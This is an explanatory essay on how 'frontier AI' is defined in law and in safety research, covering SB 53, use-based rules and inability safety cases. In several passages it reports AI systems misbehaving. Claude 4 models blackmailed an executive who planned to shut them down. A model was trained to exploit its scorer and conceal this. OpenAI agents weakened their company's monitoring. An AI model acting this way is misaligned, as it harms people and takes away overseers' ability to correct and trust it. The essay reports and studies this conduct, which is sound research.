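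Ball and Ramakrishnan admit that their approach may be inadequate if dangerous abilities spread to models well behind the frontier, and that they have no very good answer to this. Strict controls on who may possess or use such models would threaten personal liberty and might not work without close international cooperation. They would still regulate the leading developers, because some dangers will appear there first, and they would spend heavily on protecting infrastructure from attack.

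They are less worried that companies will evade the threshold by dividing their spending among subsidiaries. In banking, bankruptcy and labour law, courts and regulators can already treat related companies as one. There are also so few companies at the frontier that such a trick would be easy to notice.

### California's mixture of tests

Current state laws combine a test for models with a test for companies. California's SB 53 imposes some duties on every developer of a model above its compute threshold. Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI* explains that most of the law's duties apply only to "large" developers, those that, with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

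A hypothetical start-up has raised $3 billion from investors but earned only $40 million last year. It spent $1.2 billion on research and used 1.5 × 10²⁶ operations to train a model that can help a beginner make a biological weapon. The start-up is a frontier developer but not a large one. When it releases the model, it must publish a report that includes the company's contact details and the model's release date, supported languages and intended uses, as ZwillGen explains. But it does not have to publish a framework for assessing catastrophic risk. It also does not have to disclose its risk assessments or how far outsiders took part in evaluating the model, a duty that the Reason Foundation describes.

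If the start-up's revenue reached $2 billion in 2027, it would not become a large developer until January 2028, because the law uses the previous year's revenue. The spending rule would have covered it from the beginning. The table compares the start-up with three other invented developers.

| Developer | Any SB 53 duties? | SB 53 duties for large developers? | Ball and Ramakrishnan's $1 billion rule? |
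|---|---|---|---|
| Market leader: revenue $20 billion, research $8 billion, largest model 10²⁷ operations | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Start-up: revenue $40 million, research $1.2 billion, largest model 1.5 × 10²⁶ | Yes | No | Yes |
| Efficient giant: revenue $30 billion, research $1.1 billion, largest model 6 × 10²⁵ | No | No | Yes |
| Copyist: revenue $5 million, research $10 million, distilled model 10²⁴ | No | No | No |

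A revenue test makes sense if the aim is to spare firms that cannot afford the paperwork, but revenue is a poor guide to danger because a company can spend billions of its investors' money before it sells anything. A test based on research spending would cover that company, but neither test would cover someone who copies its model into a smaller one, which may contain the same dangerous knowledge. In the findings that introduce SB 53, which AGORA reproduces, the legislators accept that models from smaller companies or behind the frontier may pose a serious catastrophic risk in future and may need further legislation.

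Ball and Ramakrishnan also discuss a hybrid that would apply to the start-up. If a company trained a single model above the compute threshold, the law would cover all of its risky activities, whatever its revenue. They consider this a sensible intermediate step.

### Rules for particular uses

Another approach is to regulate uses of AI rather than its developers. The Consumer Federation of America (2025) argues that rules should match accurately described harms, and that a chatbot for children needs different rules from a program that sets prices. The people who deploy a system often know its risks best. For example, a hospital knows which mistakes in its appointment software would hurt a patient, and the developer of the underlying model probably does not.

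Rules for uses can also be too broad. HB 1709, a Texas bill that legislators considered until March 2025, would have required developers, distributors and many business users to write risk plans and impact assessments for AI that affected people's access to jobs, loans or health care. Ball and Ramakrishnan point out that the bill counted even small choices leading up to a final decision as decisions. An employer who advertised a job on social media might have had to write an assessment because an algorithm chose who saw the advertisement. Legislators could fix much of this problem by covering only the final choice of whom to hire.

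The other weakness, which is harder to fix, is that a model may learn to deceive people during training, before anyone uses it. Its users would have little chance of detecting this and might be deceived themselves. No customer was misusing a product when the OpenAI agents weakened the company's own monitoring. A legislature could define internal research as a regulated use, but that would in effect be a rule for developers.

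How much the law should focus on uses also depends on how many people can build a dangerous model. Anderljung and colleagues, who proposed rules for frontier developers in 2023, conceded that if millions of people had the resources to build such models, governments might have to put more effort into regulating uses and protecting society against attacks.

### AI as a normal technology

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think governments should already concentrate on protection. Their paper *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, compares AI to electricity and the internet, which changed the world but remained tools that people controlled. They expect AI's largest economic and social effects to take decades, because businesses and institutions adopt new methods slowly. They call superintelligence "incoherent as usually conceptualized"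 and argue that drastic measures against it would make things much worse if AI turned out to be a normal technology.

Slow adoption does not protect people from criminals, who can try a new tool without a committee's approval. In *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, Thompson (2026) discussed whether AI is normal, and Kapoor and Narayanan replied that month in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*. They say Thompson accepts their economic argument but thinks AI's unexpected abilities justify extraordinary limits on what companies may release.

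Kapoor and Narayanan call a measure more extraordinary the more it restricts activity before any harm has occurred, burdens people who are not directly responsible for the harm, and bypasses normal democratic procedures. The Sanders–Casar ban meets the first standard and arguably the second, but not the third, because Congress would have to pass it. The second standard fits misuse best, because a developer is much closer to being responsible when its agent attacks someone's software and no user wanted it to.

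Their main practical objection is that restrictions would delay the spread of dangerous abilities only briefly. They estimate that openly available models are only months behind the best ones, so containing these abilities would require ever stricter controls on publishing models and research. Even then, a single discovery that made training much cheaper could make the controls ineffective. They prefer resilience, a society's capacity to withstand harm and recover from it. As an example, they cite software that automatically searches other programs for flaws, which has outperformed people for years. It is free for anyone to use, including attackers, but defenders have also used it to make their systems safer. Against biological attacks, they recommend screening orders for synthetic DNA and tracking dangerous materials.

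The software example is better than the biological one. A company can fix a flaw in a program within days and send the fix to millions of computers, but nobody can do that for the human body. DNA screening may also fail if one supplier refuses to take part. Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that even in software, attackers had the advantage for a while, when 15-year-olds could bring down major websites. They also say that the US government is bad at the patient coordination that resilience needs. In *Load-Bearing*, Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026) similarly warn that organisations in critical infrastructure are adopting AI faster than they can protect against its risks.

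Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) updated the position in November in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*. They still expect people and organisations to set the pace of change, but they expect AI's abilities to keep improving quickly and take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research. So far, they see a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and its performance on open-ended ones. When they had leading agents write research papers, expert reviewers clearly rejected the results. They also expect highly capable models to remain widely available, so they call for a broad set of defences centred on resilience, with alignment as only one part.

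This is a good argument against relying on a restricted class of systems as the main defence, but the law still needs to define one. Kapoor and Narayanan count transparency and auditing requirements among the measures that both sides of the debate can support, and the law must specify who has to meet them. METR's study of Anthropic also depended on access to unreleased models, so early warning of automated research may require duties on the few companies that have such models. Because these duties don't ban anything, a rough definition is good enough for them.

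### Does the word "frontier" distract from present harms?

Some critics object to the term "frontier AI" itself. Helfrich (2024), in *The harms of terminology*, calls for people to reject it. Schneier on Security's *How the “Frontier” Became the Slogan of Uncontrolled AI* (2024) connects the word "frontier" to land grabs and gold rushes, and warns that people have long used the idea of open territory to excuse exploitation. Lawmakers could meet this objection by choosing another term, as European law already does with general-purpose models with systemic risk.

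Some critics object to the whole category, whatever it is called, because they say it draws attention away from people whom AI is harming now. Scientific American's *AI Causes Real Harm. Let’s Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype* lists wrongful arrests, surveillance, deepfake pornography and discrimination in housing. Many of these harms involve face recognition or simple scoring programs, which no frontier law covers. Nerlich (2023) reports in *Frontier AI* that before the British government's AI safety summit that year, the researcher Jack Stilgoe complained that ministers had let the industry set the agenda and that the risks under discussion were "mostly imaginary". The incidents of 2026 have made it harder to argue that the risks are mostly imaginary, but they have not weakened the complaint about the industry's influence.

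People worried about extreme risks have gained influence. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) note in *AI going rogue* that Yoshua Bengio became chair of one of the working groups on the European code of practice in 2024. To show that this came at the expense of work on present harms, critics would also need evidence that lawmakers would otherwise have done more about those harms. The record in the American states is mixed. Only three states have passed frontier laws, while Ball and Ramakrishnan counted at least a dozen with proposals like the Texas bill, which was about discrimination, though a proposal has no effect until it passes.

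Maldonado answers that frontier laws were never meant to protect privacy or civil rights, and that other laws do so by regulating how people use AI. Colorado and California have rules on automated decisions, and Illinois has amended its Human Rights Act. Maldonado would keep the two kinds of law separate so that "frontier" does not become a label for every AI problem. This is a sound reason not to stretch the definition to include a biased hiring program. But someone in a state without such rules may face the same program with weaker protection.

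## What does the definition change in safety research?

Safety researchers work with weaker systems because nobody can safely build one able to overpower humanity just to study it. The usefulness of their results depends on whether the dangerous class differs from those weaker systems in kind or only in degree. The definition also determines how long a developer can argue that a model is safe because it is too weak, and which useful designs might avoid the danger altogether.

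### Would results from weaker systems carry over?

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that researchers cannot rehearse the most important step, when AI becomes able to overpower people. Before then, developers can study their mistakes and try again. Afterward, a serious mistake may leave nobody able to correct it. Safety methods tested only on weaker AI therefore have to work on the first attempt with AI that can overpower people.

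One reason to expect trouble from strong systems is that they have options weak ones lack. A cashier who has never held the key to the safe has not shown whether they would leave the money alone. Similarly, a model with no prospect of escaping human control has little to gain from trying, so it may behave well whether its goals are good or bad.

Yudkowsky and Soares compare the problem to launching space probes, which engineers can test on the ground but can't repair in flight. NASA lost its Mars Observer in 1993, three days before it was due to reach the planet. Investigators thought a fuel line had probably burst when the spacecraft pressurised its tanks. The design had a good record in satellites that pressurised their tanks soon after launch. Waiting longer seemed a minor difference, but on the eleven-month flight to Mars, propellant had time to leak past the valves.

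Results from systems outside the class may apply to systems inside it, because planning, autonomy and knowledge of one's own situation all come in degrees. Researchers can also train a model to have a bad trait and practise finding it. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues trained a model to exploit known errors in the system that scored its answers, and to conceal that it was doing so. They then asked four teams to find out what was wrong. The three teams with access to the model's parameters and training data succeeded, and the team that could only talk to the model failed.

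Such experiments show which methods can work when someone knows the right answer. They are weaker evidence about a trait that nobody planted, which might be more deeply rooted or take a form nobody thought to look for. Anthropic's August 2026 *Risk Report* gives this kind of evidence limited weight. It concludes from experience with deliberately bad training that severe, pervasive and unknown misalignment is only "somewhat unlikely" in the company's models.

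Both sides can be partly right. A model's skill at planning may rise smoothly while its chance of winning a conflict with people goes from hopeless to good within a year. Methods for finding a hidden goal may then carry over to the more capable model, while a record of good behaviour does not. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, an Anthropic researcher who posts as evhub (2025) called most current models pretty well aligned but remained very worried about future ones.

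Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, had AI agents look for ways to train ten faults out of a model, including deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). The best methods also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. This evidence is encouraging for faults that people can already measure with public tests, but it does not settle whether the methods would work on a model that had something to gain by hiding the fault.

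### From advice to action

A better test of the boundary is whether good behaviour carries over from a text generator to an agent. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) examines a case where it had not. Anthropic had earlier tested models in fictional dilemmas. In one, an agent working through a company's email learns that an executive is having an affair and plans to shut the agent down. Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed the executive.

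Kutasov and colleagues trace this mainly to gaps in the safety training, which consisted almost entirely of conversations in which the model had no tools. This had been enough for models that people mostly used for chatting, but it did not teach Claude how to behave as an agent. Claude seems to have treated the scenario as the opening of a dramatic story and acted as AIs in fiction often do. In one test, it misbehaved more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude.

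The researchers then compared ways of training Claude Sonnet 4 to behave better. They measured how often it misbehaved, on average, in three dilemmas where it could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime.

| Extra training | Amount of text | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas in which an AI behaves well | About 30 million tokens | 15% |
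| Similar dilemmas in which it also reasons about its values | About 30 million tokens | 3% |
| More of the same | About 85 million tokens | 1% |
| Advice to people who face dilemmas of their own | 3 million tokens | About 1% |

The last row is the most surprising. In that training, the model only advised users, for example on how to settle a copyright dispute, and never had to choose an action. Yet it became much better behaved as an agent, with about a twenty-eighth of the text. The quality of the advice mattered a great deal. When the researchers left out a step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit its constitution (Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act and why), the rate rose to 19%.

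Training on near-copies of the test produced a good score but did not reduce misbehaviour in separate audits, which looked for a wider range of faults. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had undergone such training and almost never blackmailed anyone in the test, but in unfamiliar situations it misbehaved far more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5. A developer who relied on the test alone would have wrongly concluded that the problem was solved.

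Training on material even less similar to the test also helped. A model trained on documents about the constitution and stories about admirable AIs blackmailed in 19% of cases, compared with 65% without that training. In a separate experiment, the benefits of such documents lasted through later reinforcement learning.

These results count against the strongest version of the claim that agents are different in kind, because lessons from plain conversation carried over to agents. But all the models were well short of the point that Yudkowsky and Soares fear. Kutasov and colleagues worked mostly with Anthropic's small and medium-sized models and have no systematic evidence on how the methods scale. They also say their audits cannot rule out situations in which Claude would choose to do something catastrophic.

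Models can even learn different values from the same alignment training. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) showed this in *Model Spec Midtraining* by first training two models on different documents about how they were supposed to behave, then giving both identical alignment training. Good behaviour in the training examples therefore doesn't determine what a model learns from them, as with the program that learned to look for green arrows instead of the exit.

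By December 2026, Anthropic's own researchers were not treating the problem as solved. Jack Lindsey, who works on interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model), wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026) that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is a general assessment rather than an experiment, but it covers much more of the company's experience than three invented dilemmas do.

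Lindsey also reports that a research method can lose its value from one model to the next. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, so researchers learn less by reading what it writes. Partly for this reason, the team has moved away from its long-term project of explaining models completely and towards work that could improve safety within 6 to 18 months. Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced a similar change a year earlier, in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025). Both teams are betting that work on present models will be useful for later ones, which makes sense only if those models are not too different.

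### Too weak to be dangerous

A developer can avoid much of this uncertainty by showing that a model could not cause a catastrophe even if it tried. Clymer and colleagues describe this kind of argument in *Safety Cases* (2024). It has three parts:

1. Every route to the catastrophe requires some ability, such as running a month-long hacking campaign without getting caught.
2. The tests would reveal that ability if the model had it.
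3. The tests have not revealed it.

If all three are true, the model's goals hardly matter, and testers don't have to measure its propensities. In terms of Carlsmith's definition, the developer is arguing that the model lacks advanced capability, so it is not an APS system whatever its goals are.

Developers have to make the argument again for each stronger model, and the margin shrinks. Suppose the dangerous campaign would take skilled people 160 hours, and the best model has a time horizon of 27 hours. The horizon would have to double about 2.6 times to reach 160 hours, which would take about nine months at METR's recent estimate of 3.6 months per doubling. If the true horizon were 62 hours, which is within the range of error discussed earlier, it would take about five months. The 160-hour figure is invented, and a model might fail at hacking for other reasons. But a developer who relied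 on this argument would have to prepare a replacement for it well before the margin ran out.

The tests can also stop working before the model becomes dangerous. To show that a model lacks an ability, testers need tasks that it fails. If the model passes every task, they can't tell whether it is slightly better than the tests require or far better.

Anthropic and METR have been through much of this process in about a year. In October 2025, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) judged the risk of Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 contributing to a catastrophe by acting on their own to be very low, though not negligible. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) gave Opus 4's limited abilities as one reason the risk was low. By February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 had saturated Anthropic's tests of automated research, so the company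 relied on a survey of only 16 employees, which METR criticised in its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*.

Before Claude Mythos 5 was released in June, METR (2026) gave it 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not establish an upper limit on its abilities. METR still thought the model probably could not automate leading research projects lasting several weeks, because it had seen the model misread subtle instructions and choose poor measures of success, and because the results fitted the existing trend. This judgement was reasonable, but it relied on more than the tests.

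On misalignment, the August risk report first argues that Anthropic's models are unlikely to have strong "covert capabilities", roughly the ability to do harm without anyone noticing. It acknowledges that the models might have more of this ability than Anthropic believes, and that abilities might change suddenly as models grow. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blogger's summary of the document, reports that the company raised its rating of this risk from "very low" to "low".

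In METR's October assessment, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed as a best guess that the risk was low, mainly because the models' abilities were limited and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

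This review was fairly light. It used only Anthropic's internal version of the report, and the company could have vetoed publication, though it removed nothing. METR's reason for agreeing matters more than the agreement itself, because models that are safe because they are weak give no reassurance about the next model, whereas safety that came from training might have given some. A month later, Kinniment and colleagues reported that abilities relevant to AI research were improving rapidly and becoming harder to measure.

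Once a model is too strong for developers to argue that it can't do serious harm, they need evidence about its goals. Anthropic's August report already includes some, such as its experience with earlier models and its experiments with deliberately bad training. Both kinds of evidence depend on the findings carrying over to a more capable system. Developers who rely on a model's weakness are therefore putting off the question that Yudkowsky and Soares raise until a wrong answer could do the most harm.

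### Useful systems outside the class

Some researchers would rather build powerful systems that fall outside the class. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), Eric Drexler, then at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, argued that people could get the benefits of general intelligence without a general agent. He called the alternative Comprehensive AI Services. Each service does a limited task with limited time and resources, delivers the result and stops. Together the services could do almost any work, including creating new services.

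For example, one service might draft plans for a hospital, a second might look for faults in them, and a third might estimate the costs. The city would choose a plan and order the next stage. Improving the services would also be split into tasks, so AI could advance very quickly without any single system rewriting itself. Drexler also argued that a system trained with rewards need not have reward as its goal when it is used. A program trained this way to translate text may translate without seeking further rewards.

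General language models don't quite fit this picture, because one model now does work that Drexler might have divided among many. Still, people can use such a model for bounded tasks. For example, Chen and colleagues' automated researchers each worked on one fault. They searched the literature, proposed a method and trained the target model for about half an hour on a single chip. Public tests then determined whether the method worked. The automated researchers' best methods beat those of 28 experienced researchers who had up to eight hours each.

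Each automated researcher was an agent while it worked, but its task and resources were limited. Whether a collection of such services would stay outside the class depends on how people connect them. Carlsmith treats many small systems working together as one, so a company could build an APS system from individually harmless services by setting them all to pursue a single long-term goal.

Yoshua Bengio and colleagues propose removing agency from the core of the system. Their paper, *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), describes a "Scientist AI" that explains the world without trying to change it. They divide agency into intelligence, goal-directedness and affordances (the means of acting on the world). Scientist AI would keep the intelligence and minimize the other two.

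It would have two main parts. A world model proposes theories that could explain the data and estimates how likely each one is. An inference machine then uses the theories to answer questions, and its answers are probabilities:

P(answer | question, data) = Σ P(answer | question, theory) × P(theory | data)

Suppose the owner of the firm with late-paying customers asks whether one of them will pay within a week of getting a reminder. The system assigns a 70% probability to the theory that the customer is short of money, which would make the chance of payment 20%. It assigns 30% to the theory that the invoice got lost, which would make the chance 90%. The answer is 0.7 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.9 = 41%. If the customer has written that the cheque is in the post, the system treats the message as evidence that the customer wrote this, and the claim itself may or may not be true.

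Training a chatbot on people's approval rewards it for giving answers they like. Scientist AI would favor one answer over another only if it were more probable given the data. Keeping all the plausible theories should also stop it from becoming overconfident when the data fit several of them. These advantages depend on training the system to estimate probabilities accurately, which is very hard when the possible theories can be about anything in the world. The 2025 paper sets out a research plan and reports no working system that could compete with leading language models. Bengio founded a non-profit, LawZero, that June to pursue the idea.

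| Design | How it would stay outside the class | What could bring it in |
|---|---|---|
| Comprehensive AI Services | No service pursues a goal beyond its own limited task | People connect the services in pursuit of one long-term goal |
| Scientist AI | It predicts, but does not choose or carry out actions | Someone adds a scaffold that acts on its predictions |

The scaffold in the second row could be very simple. The owner's program could get Scientist AI's estimate of the chance of payment after each of a hundred possible letters, send the letter with the highest estimate, and repeat this every morning. Scientist AI would still have no goal of its own, but the whole system would plan and act, much like the debt-collecting agent. A developer would therefore have to train the predictor correctly and also control what others could build around it.

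### Do tools turn into agents?

In 2012 Holden Karnofsky, who later led Open Philanthropy, suggested that advanced AI could work like Google Maps, which recommends a route and leaves the driving to the user. The pseudonymous writer Gwern replied in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016) that such tools would be outcompeted by AIs that act on their own.

The first is economic. People usually want a result, and having a person approve every step is slow and expensive. A firm that let its AI trade shares or answer customers directly would have an advantage over one that waited for human approval. The second is that agents are better than tools at thinking and learning, even when the final product is only an answer. An agent can decide which documents to read, which experiment to run and when to stop and check its work, while a tool can only use what somebody gives it.

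The economic prediction has held up well for language models. ChatGPT was a text generator when it came out in late 2022. By the spring of 2023, OpenAI was connecting it to outside services, and hobbyists had built Auto-GPT, a scaffold that let GPT-4 set itself tasks, though it often got stuck. Anthropic released a model that could operate a computer in October 2024 and a coding agent in early 2025. These changes happened because developers and customers kept choosing to add the missing parts. Safety training sometimes came later, as Kutasov and colleagues found with Claude 4.

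The record on learning is more mixed. Language models got most of their broad knowledge by predicting text, a passive task in which they don't choose what to read, and this supports the tool side of the argument. But from 2024, developers increasingly used reinforcement learning to teach models to reason at length and finish tasks, and the large gains in time horizons came in the same period. The automated researchers are also evidence for Gwern's view, because they could try a method, look at the result and try again. A system that only answered questions would have needed a person to run each experiment.

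Tools have survived where people want only an answer. Biologists use AlphaFold to find the shape of a protein, for example, and would gain little if it could also take actions such as sending emails. Other customers want software repaired or a debt collected, and advice leaves most of that work undone. Gwern's argument is about incentives, so it would be weaker if a government banned some agents, as Cohen and colleagues propose, or made their developers pay for any harm, as Aguirre proposes. Without such rules, Scientist AI would have to be good enough that customers would do the rest of the work themselves rather than add a short program to do it for them.
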